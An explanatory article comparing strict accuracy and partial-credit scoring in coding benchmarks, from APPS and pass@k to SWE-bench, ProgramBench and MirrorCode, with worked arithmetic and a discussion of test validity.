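# Strict accuracy and partial credit in code and mathematics benchmarks

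## Strict accuracy and test case average: definitions and origin

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic way of marking solutions. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare language models, the AI systems that write text and code, and to track their progress over time. Most of these benchmarks mark a solution by running it on a number of tests, so their designers must decide how to score a program that passes only some of them. *Strict accuracy* counts a solution only if it passes every test, so a program that passes 17 out of 20 scores zero. A *partial credit* rule gives some credit for the tests passed, and the simplest version would give this program 85% of a point.

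Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, reported both strict accuracy and test case average for the same programs. Strict accuracy was a fraction of the test case average, and they suggested that later researchers might report only strict accuracy.

### How a coding benchmark works

The model receives a problem statement in ordinary language and writes a program. Each problem has a test suite, a list of test cases that each pair an input with the output a correct program would give. Software called a harness runs the model's program on every input and compares the actual output with the expected one. For example, one problem in APPS asks for a function that computes the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Hendrycks and colleagues show a test case for this problem in which the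 input is the citation counts 1, 4, 1, 4, 2, 1, 3, 5 and 6, and the expected output is 4.

A program fails a test case if it crashes on the input, and usually also if it takes too long. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) set a three-second limit when they tested OpenAI's Codex model on APPS in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They found that some programs gave no wrong answers but ran out of time on some inputs.

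Designers hide some or all of the test cases from the model while it writes its solution. Without these hidden tests, a model could write a program that only recognises the test inputs and prints the matching outputs. Programming contests also show a few worked examples in the problem statement and judge solutions on many more. Newer benchmarks set much larger tasks but keep this structure. Each task in the 2026 benchmark DeepSWE is a folder in the format of Harbor, a framework for running benchmarks. The folder holds the instructions, a recipe for rebuilding the software environment, the hidden tests and a reference solution. The model never receives the tests or the reference solution.

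Running the code replaced the older practice of comparing its text with a reference solution, often using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. Comparing text can misjudge code because correct programs can look different from each other, and a single wrong character can make a program incorrect. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. On APPS, BLEU scores rose as the problems got harder, even though the models did worse.

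### APPS and its two formulas

APPS, short for Automated Programming Progress Standard, holds 10,000 Python problems. Hendrycks and colleagues collected them from sites where programmers practise and compete, including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces, and set half of them aside as the test set. They sorted the problems into three levels:

- Introductory problems suit a programmer with a year or two of experience and need no complicated algorithm. Counting the vowels in a string is one.
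- Interview problems resemble the questions in technical job interviews, and may call for data structures such as trees and graphs.
- Competition problems match the most advanced school and university contests.

The test set has 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems, with an average of 21.2 test cases per problem. Some problems have only two, and the authors checked by hand how many wrong programs had passed the smallest test suites.

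For the two scores, let $P$ be the number of problems and $C_p$ the number of test cases for problem $p$. Let $s_{p,c}$ be 1 if the model's program for problem $p$ gives the expected output on test case $c$, and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{test case average} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{s_{p,1}+s_{p,2}+\dots+s_{p,C_p}}{C_p}$$

$$\text{strict accuracy} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(s_{p,1}\times s_{p,2}\times\dots\times s_{p,C_p}\right)$$

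The first formula takes the share of test cases passed on each problem and averages those shares over all problems. The second multiplies the ones and zeros for each problem's test cases, so a problem contributes 1 if its solution passes every test case (a *full pass*) and 0 otherwise. Both scores give each problem the same weight, regardless of how many test cases it has.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a problem asks for a program that takes a list of positive whole numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value, or −1 if there is none. A model writes a program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item, and the test suite has five test cases.

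| Input | Expected output | Program's output | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10, 40, 20, 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 5, 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7, 7, 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | crash | 0 |

On this problem the test case average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.6, and the strict score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 = 0. The two failures are *corner cases*, inputs that the statement allows but that a programmer easily forgets. If the model changes the program to remove duplicates before sorting, the program passes the fourth test case too, and its test case average rises to 0.8 while its strict score stays at 0. The strict score rises to 1 only when the program also handles the one-item list.

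### The scores of 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four then-current models. They first trained GPT-Neo, which is openly available, and two sizes of GPT-2 on APPS problems. The much larger GPT-3 got only two worked examples in its prompt. All figures are percentages, and the label after a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Test case average: introductory | interview | competition | Strict accuracy: introductory | interview | competition |
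|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 5.64 | 6.93 | 4.37 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 7.40 | 9.11 | 5.05 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 14.68 | 9.85 | 6.54 | 3.90 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3 175B | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

GPT-Neo did best, passing an average of 14.68% of the test cases per introductory problem, but it fully solved only 39 of those 1,000 problems (3.90%). No model fully solved any competition problem. Over the whole test set of 5,000 problems, the strict scores correspond to 56 solved problems for GPT-Neo, 34 for the larger GPT-2, 20 for the smaller one and 3 for GPT-3.

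The competition results show the reason for adding a second metric. All four models score zero on strict accuracy, while their test case averages range from 0.21% to 6.54% and rank the three trained models by size. However, the test case average may not measure skill as cleanly as this ranking suggests. Both GPT-2 models passed a larger share of test cases on interview problems than on introductory ones, even though interview problems are meant to be harder. Their strict accuracy falls with difficulty, as expected.

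### What the authors recommended

Hendrycks and colleagues observed that programs often pass some test cases without covering every corner case. They kept the test case average because "strict accuracy may currently obscure model improvements". Their recommendation for later work was tentative: "Future research may only use strict accuracy when models become sufficiently capable."

That last sentence means that researchers could in time report only strict accuracy. Out of context, it could be read as saying that nobody should use the metric until models improve, but the paper itself uses it. The preprint's wording, "may eventually only use strict accuracy", is clearer.

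The advice therefore permits researchers to drop the lenient score once models become capable enough, though the authors did not specify a threshold. They did not write that researchers must drop it at that point, or that it would become misleading. They gave only one reason for reporting the lenient score, which was that strict scores stuck near zero do not show real progress. That reason no longer applies once strict scores are well above zero.

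The advice also rests on a standard for finished code that does not depend on how good the models are. "Eventually, generated solutions should pass all test cases including corner cases", they wrote. An earlier poster by Hendrycks and colleagues shows the ranking of the two scores more clearly. It calls the strict score "Accuracy" and likens it to the way companies mark coding interviews. The lenient score is "Accuracy (w/ Partial Credit)", which they included because models often wrote partial solutions. The target was a full pass from the start, and partial credit was a concession to weak models. The APPS paper states this standard but offers little argument against the view that a program can be valuable even if it fails on a one-item list. The designers of ProgramBench, a 2026 benchmark, later argued for the standard.

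### From APPS to the benchmarks of 2026

The full-pass rule is older than APPS. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) asked a system to turn line-by-line descriptions into C++ programs. They accepted a program only if it compiled and passed all the public test cases, which the system could use, and all the hidden ones. They gave no partial credit for passing most of the tests.

Chen and colleagues adopted this rule while models still scored low under it. With one attempt per problem, Codex fully solved 4.14% of the introductory APPS problems, barely more than GPT-Neo, though Codex had no special training on APPS. They still wrote of the lenient score, "We avoid this metric". They understood the APPS paper to have reported it only to reduce the variance of the measurements while strict results were so low.

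They had another way of getting off the floor, which was to allow more attempts. Their main measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is a full pass. To estimate it, they generated $n$ programs for each problem, counted the number $c$ that passed every test, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n all fail. For $k = 1$ the expression reduces to $c/n$, the share of attempts that pass every test. *Pass@1* is therefore the same measure as strict accuracy, and Chen and colleagues list GPT-Neo's 3.90% as a pass@1 score. With a thousand attempts per problem, Codex's score rose from 4.14% to 25.02% on introductory problems and from 0.02% to 3.23% on competition problems. Each success still requires a program that passes every test. The higher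 scores take much more computing and measure something different, since a user who gets one program cannot pick the best of a thousand.

In 2025 and 2026 the full pass became the usual basis for headline coding scores. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the best-known benchmark of software repair, gives a model a real code base and a description of a fault or missing feature. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the harness applies the model's patch (its set of changes to the code) and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair, while pass-to-pass tests already passed and should still pass. The task counts as "resolved" only if every test passes. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' own documents, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 resolved 95.5% of these tasks and 80.3% of those on the harder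 SWE-bench Pro. The APPS paper raised the concern that strict scoring could hide improvement. That concern no longer applies at scores this high, although they may soon leave too little room to measure further gains.

DeepSWE follows the same rule. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects, and Epoch AI reports its results as pass@1 over four runs of the full set, counting a run that exceeds its time limit as a failure. Results on Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks, are also given as the share of tasks resolved. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item on the release of Claude Opus 5, reports that the model resolved 43.5% of tasks in version 3.0.

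FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, combines strict accuracy with partial credit. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of open-source projects wrote both the tasks and the marking criteria. Some criteria, such as correct behaviour, are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would reject a patch that failed any one of them. Others concern style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all earns a weighted score across all the criteria. Partial credit therefore separates acceptable patches from better ones but gives nothing to a patch that is nearly acceptable. Cognition also publishes a plain pass rate, though Epoch AI charts the weighted score.

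OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model's release in September 2026, reports coding scores of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 74.1% on DeepSWE and 53.3% on the main set of FrontierCode. It also reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary desktop software, and labels that result a "partial score". The DeepSWE score counts only full passes, but the announcement does not label it that way.

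Some research papers still report the lenient score. *SpecCoder* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write code, reports both pass@1 and an average pass ratio, using the APPS formulas in slightly different notation. It includes the average pass ratio to capture partly correct programs, the same reason the APPS poster gave.

Mathematics benchmarks involve a similar choice. A marker can check only whether the final answer is right, or read a proof and give it partial credit, for example three marks out of seven for a sound start.

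## How the two scores relate arithmetically

On the same programs and tests, strict accuracy can never exceed the test case average. A program that passes all its tests contributes 1 to both scores, and any other program contributes 0 to strict accuracy and between 0 and 1 to the average. The two scores are equal if every program passes either all of its tests or none of them, and otherwise strict accuracy is lower.

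The gap between the scores is the credit that unsolved problems earn. Let $S$ be strict accuracy, $T$ the test case average, and $m$ the mean share of tests passed on problems without a full pass. Then

$$T = S + (1 - S)\,m$$

For GPT-Neo on the introductory APPS problems, $T$ is 0.1468 and $S$ is 0.039, so $m$ is about 0.11. Programs that failed at least one test passed about 11% of their tests on average.

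The inequality holds only if the lenient score is averaged problem by problem. Some benchmarks instead pool the tests, dividing the number passed by the total number across all problems. Suppose one problem has 2 tests and another has 98, and a model passes both tests on the first problem and none on the second. Its strict accuracy and test case average are both 50%, but its pooled share is 2%. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, averages over tasks so that each task has equal weight however many tests it has.

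### The lowest possible strict score

A high average also guarantees a certain strict score. Suppose every problem has $C$ tests. A program that is not a full pass fails at least one of them, so it loses at least $1/C$ of the credit for its problem. Such programs make up a share $1 - S$ of the total, so the average must fall short of 1 by at least $(1 - S)/C$. Rearranging gives

$$S \ge 1 - C\,(1 - T)$$

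With 21 tests per problem and an average of 99%, the lower bound is 1 − 21 × 0.01 = 0.79, so strict accuracy lies between 79% and 99%. With an average of 95%, the formula gives a negative number, so strict accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. With $C$ tests per problem, the bound is above zero only when the average exceeds $1 - 1/C$, which is 95.2% for 21 tests.

If problems have different numbers of tests, $C$ must be the largest of those numbers, because all the failures might fall on the problems with the most tests. APPS averages 21.2 tests per problem, but its suites vary in size, so its true bound is looser than this example suggests. The bound is almost useless for very large suites. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can rebuild whole programs, such as SQLite, from the compiled program and its documentation. The median task has 770 tests.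 If every task had that many, the average would have to exceed 99.87% to guarantee that a model passed every test on at least one task.

### If every test were a separate chance

A simple model predicts a value between these limits. Suppose a program passes each of $C$ tests independently with probability $p$. The expected test case average is then $p$, and the chance of passing every test is $p^C$. With $p$ = 0.95 and 21 tests, the chance of a full pass is about 0.34.

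| Tests per problem | Full passes if $p$ = 95% | if $p$ = 99% | if $p$ = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 93% | 99% |
| 21 | 34% | 81% | 98% |
| 770 | below 0.01% | 0.04% | 46% |

A model that passes 99.9% of tests would therefore fail more than half of the tasks with 770 tests. On the largest ProgramBench task, which has 14,645 tests, its chance of passing every test would be less than one in two million.

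Strict accuracy also rises steeply as $p$ approaches 100%. With 21 tests, raising $p$ from 90% to 99% raises strict accuracy from 11% to 81%, so steady improvement in the average score can look like a sudden jump in ability when measured by strict accuracy. A program can pass every test and still fail on untested inputs. One that is right on only 95% of inputs would pass 21 randomly chosen tests about a third of the time.

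When the average test pass rate is high, strict accuracy is close to its minimum if test failures are independent. With an average of 99% and 21 tests per program, independent failures give a strict accuracy of 81%, while the lowest possible is 79%. Rare, independent failures seldom occur in the same program, so almost every failed test makes a different program count as incorrect.

### Why real failures cluster

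Actual strict scores are often much higher than $p^C$ predicts. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on changes to the software that surrounds machine-learning models, such as data pipelines and monitoring. Its evaluation set has 187 tasks and 1,299 tests, or about seven per task. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 68.7% of the pooled tests. If the tests were independent, it would have completed about 7% of the tasks, but it completed 31.2%. On the introductory APPS problems, GPT-Neo passed an average of 14.68% of each problem's tests. Even if every problem had only two tests, the smallest number in APPS, independence would predict that GPT-Neo passed every test on 2.2% of the problems, but it did so on 3.9%.

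Part of the explanation is that some problems are easier than others. Suppose a model passes every test on half of the problems and has a 90% chance of passing each test on the other half. It still passes 95% of tests on average, but with 21 tests per problem its strict accuracy is 55%, instead of the 34% it would get with a 95% chance on every test.

A single fault can also fail many tests at once. A program with a syntax error cannot run, so it fails every test. Hendrycks and colleagues found syntax errors in about 59% of GPT-3's programs for introductory problems. In MLOps-Bench, faulty or missing imports, the lines that load other code, accounted for 20% to 36% of each agent's failed tasks. An import error stops every test that needs the affected file.

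Smaller faults can also cause clusters of failures. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) reports repeated observations that the inputs on which a program fails tend to lie next to each other, in blocks or strips, rather than at isolated points. The flawed second-largest-value program described earlier, for example, fails on every list in which the largest value appears twice, so a test suite with ten such lists would record ten failures from one mistake.

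Such a mistake can persist across repeated attempts. On one task in *IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three models each passed 91.7% of the tests on all five attempts, which fits 11 tests out of 12. If each test had independently had an 11-in-12 chance of being passed, each attempt would have had a 35% chance of a full pass, and the probability of 15 attempts without one would have been about 0.15%. Mateega and colleagues think the likely cause was an edge case or a mismatch in the required output format. Two other models solved the task completely on their attempts, so it was possible to pass all the tests.

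Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, studied this overlap in wrong programs submitted to programming contests. They recorded each program as a row of ones and zeros showing which tests it failed and which it passed, then calculated how many rows were linearly independent. For most problems the number was below 20, and for a few it approached 30. Many tests therefore repeat what others already detect, so a suite of several hundred may amount to far fewer separate tests than the exponent in $p^C$ implies.

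Two models can have the same average partial-credit score but very different strict scores, because failed tests can be concentrated in a few problems or spread across many. For example, two hypothetical models might each be tested on 100 problems with 20 tests per problem.

| | What happens | Test case average | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Passes every test on 90 problems, crashes on the other 10 | 90% | 90% |
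| Model B | Fails 2 of the 20 tests on every problem | 90% | 0% |

If test failures were independent, the strict score would be 12%. A user of Model A gets a working program nine times out of ten, while a user of Model B always gets one that needs repair. The amount of work the repair takes depends on the two failed tests, which neither score measures.

A milder version occurs in *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sets agents 50 tasks from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. GPT-5.1 in the Cursor coding tool and GLM-4.6 in Codex both passed 19.6% of the 449 tests, but GPT-5.1 completed one task and GLM-4.6 completed six. The tests search the text of the patch for the expected changes and do not run the app, so the result illustrates the arithmetic better than it measures working software.

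### What happens when a suite grows

Adding a test to a suite can only lower strict accuracy or leave it unchanged, because a program that already failed still fails, and one that passed every test may fail the new one. The average can rise or fall. The flawed second-largest-value program passed three of its five tests, or 60%. Adding three ordinary lists would raise its score to six out of eight, or 75%, while adding three lists with a repeated maximum would lower it to three out of eight, or 37.5%. Its strict score would stay at zero in both cases.

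*OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plots this effect on 232 problems from two programming competitions. The strict scores of all the plotted models fell as the number of test cases increased. If each larger suite contains the smaller one, the scores could not have risen, but the size of the fall shows how many wrong programs the smaller suites had accepted.

Strict scores from suites of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. A model with a 99% chance of passing each independent test would score 93% on a benchmark with seven tests per problem and 0.04% on one with 770. Clustering makes the real difference smaller by an amount that depends on how much the tests overlap, so the number of tests alone is not enough to convert one score into the other.

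The test case average can also be inflated by tests that passed before the agent made any changes. Each task in *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) is to update a Python project to its next release. The tasks have 874 tests on average, and about 793 of these check behaviour that already works. An agent that changed nothing would pass about 91% of the pooled tests without completing any task. Le and colleagues avoid this with a measure called Fix Rate, which counts only the tests that failed before the update and drops to zero for a task if the patch breaks any test that used to pass. Like the test case average, Fix Rate can never be lower than the strict score, since every full pass earns 1.

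### When the two scores rank models differently

Models with equal averages can have different strict scores, so a model can lead on one measure and trail on the other. On the APPS interview problems, GPT-Neo 2.7B had a higher average than GPT-2 1.5B (9.85% to 9.11%) but lower strict accuracy (0.57% to 0.70%). By the equation for $m$, GPT-Neo's unsuccessful programs passed 9.3% of their tests, against 8.5% for GPT-2. This difference more than offset GPT-Neo's smaller number of full passes and gave it the higher average.

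That smaller number is hard to distinguish from chance. GPT-Neo solved 17 of the 3,000 interview problems and GPT-2 solved 21, a difference of four. If the two results came from separate samples of problems, the standard error of the difference, its typical size from chance alone, would be about six problems.

The models attempted the same problems, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question in that situation. Only the problems that one model solved and the other did not can then separate them. The case most favourable to GPT-2 is that it solved all 17 problems GPT-Neo solved and four more. If the models were equally good, four such problems would still all favour the same model one time in eight, just as four coin tosses would all land the same way. Researchers usually require a probability of one in twenty or less. If the models shared fewer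 solutions, there would be more disagreements in both directions and the evidence would be weaker still, so the gap in strict accuracy is not statistically significant whatever the overlap.

GPT-Neo's lead of 0.74 percentage points on the average is uncertain too. The standard error for two separate samples could be as large as 0.76 points, though it would reach that maximum only if every program passed all of its tests or none, because partial scores vary less. The two averages alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the lead is real. When Hendrycks and colleagues took the best of five programs per problem, GPT-2 moved ahead on the average, with 13.84% against 13.19%, and kept its lead on strict accuracy, with 1.03% against 0.80%, so both measures ranked the models in the same order.

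Other reversals involve similarly small differences, including one in *AixBench* (2022), a test of Java code generation. In SWE-Bench Mobile, GLM-4.6 in Codex completed one more task than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same tool but passed 38 fewer tests. When Tian and colleagues ran another agent three times, its results also varied by one task. These cases show that the two scores can produce different rankings, but they give little reason to believe that either ranking is correct.

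Noise of this kind is common in model comparisons. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, a paired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of about 8 percentage points to be statistically significant. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

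Tests on the same task tend to pass or fail together, so counting individual tests does not remove the problem. If the 1,299 tests in MLOps-Bench were independent, the 95% confidence interval around Codex's 68.7% would run from about 66% to 71%. Tran and colleagues report a much wider interval, from 54.0% to 75.6%.

### A harder standard and a better measure

Strict accuracy is the harder standard by construction, but that does not show that it measures the quality of programs better. A benchmark that awarded a point only to models that solved every problem in it would be harder still, but nearly every model would score zero, and researchers would learn almost nothing about the differences between them.

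Whether the strict score is the better measure depends on whether programs that pass every test are correct and useful, and on how much less useful those that fail only a few are. To find out, researchers have to judge the programs by something other than the tests that produced the scores, such as a larger set of tests or a review by an experienced programmer.

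## The argument for counting only full passes

The argument for reporting only full passes has four premises:

1. A benchmark should measure whether the model did the task.
2. A program that fails any valid test has not done the task.
3. The share of tests passed is a poor measure of how much of a program works.
4. Models are now good enough for strict scores to tell them apart.

If all four premises hold, researchers lose nothing of value by reporting strict accuracy alone. The advice in the APPS paper rested on something close to premises 1, 2 and 4. Yang and colleagues added premise 3 in 2026, when they chose the main score for ProgramBench. Only premise 4 depends on the models available at the time.

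### How ProgramBench judges a program

Each of the 200 tasks gives an agent, meaning a language model that issues commands to a computer, a compiled program and its documentation. The agent must write source code and a build script for a new program that behaves the same way. It may use any programming language and run the original on any input, but it cannot read or decompile the executable file and has no internet access. The originals range from a 212-line tool to very large programs such as the video converter FFmpeg, with a median of 8,635 lines of code.

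Yang and colleagues had a second agent write the tests, and this one could read the original source code. It ran the program on chosen inputs, recorded the results, and turned them into tests that check for the same behaviour. It then looked for lines of source code that no test had reached and wrote more tests for those. About a fifth of the tests came from the projects' own suites. A final filter removed every test that the original program did not pass consistently, leaving 248,853. One test for the compression tool zstd compresses random bytes, changes one byte of the compressed file, and then requires the program's integrity check to report an error.

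A task counts as resolved only if the new program passes every test. Yang and colleagues explain on the benchmark's official website that they count only the programs that models build completely because they wanted to know whether language models can build programs from scratch. They rejected the average share of tests passed as "extremely misleading", because every task includes very simple tests, such as what the program prints for `--help`. They also considered a threshold of 95% or 99%, but objected that 1% of the largest suite is still more than 100 tests and that even one failure can be a sign of severe problems.

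The number of failures that a threshold permits varies greatly with the size of the suite:

| Suite | Tests | Failures permitted at 95% | at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 224 | 11 | 2 |
| Median | 770 | 38 | 7 |
| Largest | 14,645 | 732 | 146 |

The leaderboard nevertheless has a column for "almost resolved" tasks, on which a program passes at least 95% of the tests. Yang and colleagues present it as a stopgap until the primary metric can separate all the models. In their paper of May 2026, none of the nine models resolved any task, so the primary metric alone would have tied them all. The leaderboard sorts models by resolved tasks, then by almost resolved tasks, and finally by the rejected metric, the average pass rate.

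Unlike the test case average, a threshold is all-or-nothing, so a program that passes only the simple tests earns no credit. The disadvantage is that a program that improves from passing 40% of the tests to passing 90% also earns no credit.

### Finished work and useful drafts

Task completion is the right measure for someone who wants to hand over a job and use the result as is. A programmer who expects to check and edit the result may care more about how much work it saves.

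*AixBench* tested two products on 175 Java methods, short units of code that each do one job. It preferred the test case average because it aimed to measure how much the generated code helps a developer. A program that passes 90% of the test cases is, in the paper's words, "already good enough to help a developer implement that task", yet it earns nothing under pass@1.

The choice of metric changed which product came first. aiXcoder XL fully solved 86 methods (49.14%) and GitHub Copilot 81 (46.29%), but Copilot had the higher average score, 69.55% to 68.68%. Seven of the eight authors worked for the company behind aiXcoder, but they preferred the average, on which their own product trailed. They concluded that the two products performed about equally well, and gaps this small don't support a stronger conclusion.

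The 90% remark was an intuition that they did not test, and it only partly fits their metric. Based on their totals, the methods that aiXcoder failed to solve passed about 38% of their tests on average, and Copilot's about 43%, so much of the partial credit goes to programs far below the 90% mark. Even if a program that passes 90% of its tests is a useful draft, one that passes 40% may take longer to understand and repair than to write from scratch.

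The same paper also measures helpfulness more directly. On a separate set of 161 tasks, people rated the correctness of each method from 1 to 4. A fully working method earned 4, one that needed a little modification earned 3, and one with only the core function earned 2. These ratings also give partial credit, but they are based on how much work remains rather than how many tests pass. Copilot averaged 2.99 and aiXcoder 2.95.

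Premise 1 is therefore sound for delegated work but doubtful for assisted work. ProgramBench tests delegated work, since nobody helps the agent or repairs its program afterwards, but its score covers only the program's behaviour. In an interview with Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training and evaluation data, Yang imagined a model that scores 80% on ProgramBench but writes everything in single Python files. He called that "a meaningful end state" but added that "we can ask more out of the models".

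### What one failed test can mean

Premise 2 looks true by definition. If a valid test checks something the task requires, a program that fails the test does not meet that requirement. ProgramBench's instructions require a program with "identical behavior", so any difference in behavior from the original is a failure under those instructions. The definition does not determine how much the failure matters.

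Suppose two agents rebuild zstd, and each program fails one test out of 770. The first prints part of its help text on the wrong line. The second fails the integrity test described above, so it can report that a damaged backup is intact, and the user may delete the original files. Most people would use the first program, but nobody should trust the second. Both programs score 0 under strict accuracy and 99.87% under the test case average.

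Neither score distinguishes cosmetic faults from lost data, so the strict score is too harsh on the former and the average is too lenient on the latter. For someone who cannot inspect the failures, rejecting a good program is usually safer than accepting a bad one. This supports the strict score as the more cautious choice, but not as a better measure of how much the model achieved.

The type of test doesn't reliably show how severe a failure is either. A misplaced line in a help text is harmless, but the same slip in a table that another program reads could break that program. Formatting also matters when people maintain code together. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted formatting problems among the faults that would stop a project from accepting an agent's patch as it stood. Many such faults take only minutes to fix, so "not done"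 can mean that a patch needs anything from a quick correction to a new design.

Yang and colleagues decided not to separate important behaviour from incidental behaviour. After several rounds of annotation, they concluded that the distinction is often subjective and that making it does not scale to a large benchmark. They point out that the eighth decimal digit of a result may be irrelevant in one program but vital in another that computes a satellite's path. This is a fair reason not to assign weights by hand, but making every test decisive is also a judgement about importance. It can have odd results. Because the original program is the specification, a rebuilt program that fixed one of the original's bugs would fail any test that recorded the bug.

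A case from a similar benchmark shows how hard it is to apply the premise consistently. *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, developed by Epoch AI with METR, in which models rebuild 25 programs and a solution must pass 100% of the tests. The page's main example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI writes that Claude Opus 4.7 "solved it in 14 hours" for $251, and believes the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

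Epoch AI adds in a footnote that the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one edge case in a niche command that edits date annotations. It acknowledges that this is not strictly a solution but considers the result "near-perfect". Its main text therefore describes the program as solved, although the program fails under Epoch AI's own rule. For most users of gotree, "solved" is the better description.

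There were other near misses. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode team's finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and that four of the other eight had a run above 99%. Yang and colleagues are right that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, but gotree shows that it doesn't always, so someone has to read the failures to find out which ones do.

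### The dispute over solvability

Premise 2 applies only to valid tests, and benchmarks sometimes contain invalid ones. For example, OpenAI found tests in one coding benchmark that enforced details missing from the prompt. The main dispute about ProgramBench is whether its tests are valid.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some tests check behaviour that an agent without the source code would never think to look for, because the agent that wrote the tests could read the source. The post's extreme example is a program with a backdoor, which behaves normally unless a user types one secret string. If the string had 20 lowercase letters, there would be about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and an agent could observe the hidden behaviour only by typing the right one.

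The post also gives a real example from Seqtk, a toolkit for genetic sequence data and one of the 200 programs. According to the post, the tests cover two Seqtk subcommands that are missing from the documentation given to the agent.

Yang and colleagues had anticipated the general objection in their paper. Every test checks behaviour that an agent can observe by running the original program with the same command, and the original passes every test. They argue that a task is difficult but not impossible if an agent never thinks of the right command, because thorough exploration is part of what the benchmark measures. They agree that testing functions that no documentation or help text reveals would be unfair, but they reviewed all 200 programs and found no such functions. An audit also found no test that used an undocumented flag or subcommand.

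Their strongest evidence is not enough to prove their case. The original program's perfect score shows that the tests are consistent with each other, but not that an outsider can discover everything they check. The post and the audit also contradict each other on seqtk. The post names the task and the two subcommands, so its claim is easy to check, while the audit summarizes a very large review. If the post is right, the audit missed at least one case.

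The two names have only four and five letters, and a small program starts in milliseconds, so an agent could in principle try every combination, about 12 million. But Yang and colleagues say they do not want to encourage such random probing. A model might also remember the subcommands from seqtk's public source code, although the instructions tell it to work from observation alone. Such a test would measure persistence or memory more than the ability to build software.

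The post documents only one unfair task, which would lower the highest possible score from 100% to 99.5%. The post's title is also too strong, because GPT-5.5 had fully resolved a task by 11 May, five days after the date on the paper.

One commenter under the post found 79 ignored tests in a single task, about 10% of its total, with a note that the original program had failed them, and took this as evidence that the suite was unreliable. These tests are ignored because the filter described earlier removes any test that the original program fails, so they cannot lower a model's score. They do show that the test-writing agent makes mistakes, and the filter cannot remove an unfair test that the original program passes.

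Another commenter asked how humans would do. Yang and colleagues did not run a formal human study, but they estimate that an average task could take a person or team days, weeks or even months. Without a human result, the claim that the tasks are feasible depends on the benchmark's design and on what models have achieved so far.

MirrorCode provides a useful comparison because it keeps the full-pass rule but gives the agent more information.

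| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs to rebuild | 200 | 25 |
| What the agent receives | Executable and documentation | Executable, documentation and example tests |
| Share of tests hidden | All | 34% on average |
| Feedback before submission | None from the tests | Results on the visible tests |
| Rule for success | Every test | Every test |

Epoch AI supplies the example tests to show which parts of the program the agent has to reproduce. Yang and colleagues report that the MirrorCode team also checked by hand that a human engineer could feasibly rebuild its first programs. Yang and colleagues chose not to do the same for ProgramBench.

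Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56% on MirrorCode, according to The Decoder, but resolved no tasks in the original ProgramBench paper. The benchmarks differ in ways besides test fairness that could explain the gap. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per task on ProgramBench, compared with $251 for the gotree run on MirrorCode. A run on another MirrorCode program lasted 19 days. ProgramBench allows six hours, but agents seldom used all of it and submitted their programs voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. An agent with visible tests can see that its program is unfinished and keep working, while a ProgramBench agent has to judge this for itself.

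### Does the share of tests passed measure anything?

Yang and colleagues distrust the share of tests passed because it does not reliably match the share of the program that works, and because simple tests inflate it. Their own work on the tests provides some evidence for this.

Early versions of the suites contained many weak tests. One ran the help command and checked only that the program did not report an error. To measure the problem, Yang and colleagues ran the tests on a dummy program that was obviously wrong, and it passed 18.5% of them on average. They then built an automatic checker that flagged weak tests for the agent to rewrite, which reduced the dummy's pass rate to 3.7%. They deleted every remaining test that the dummy passed.

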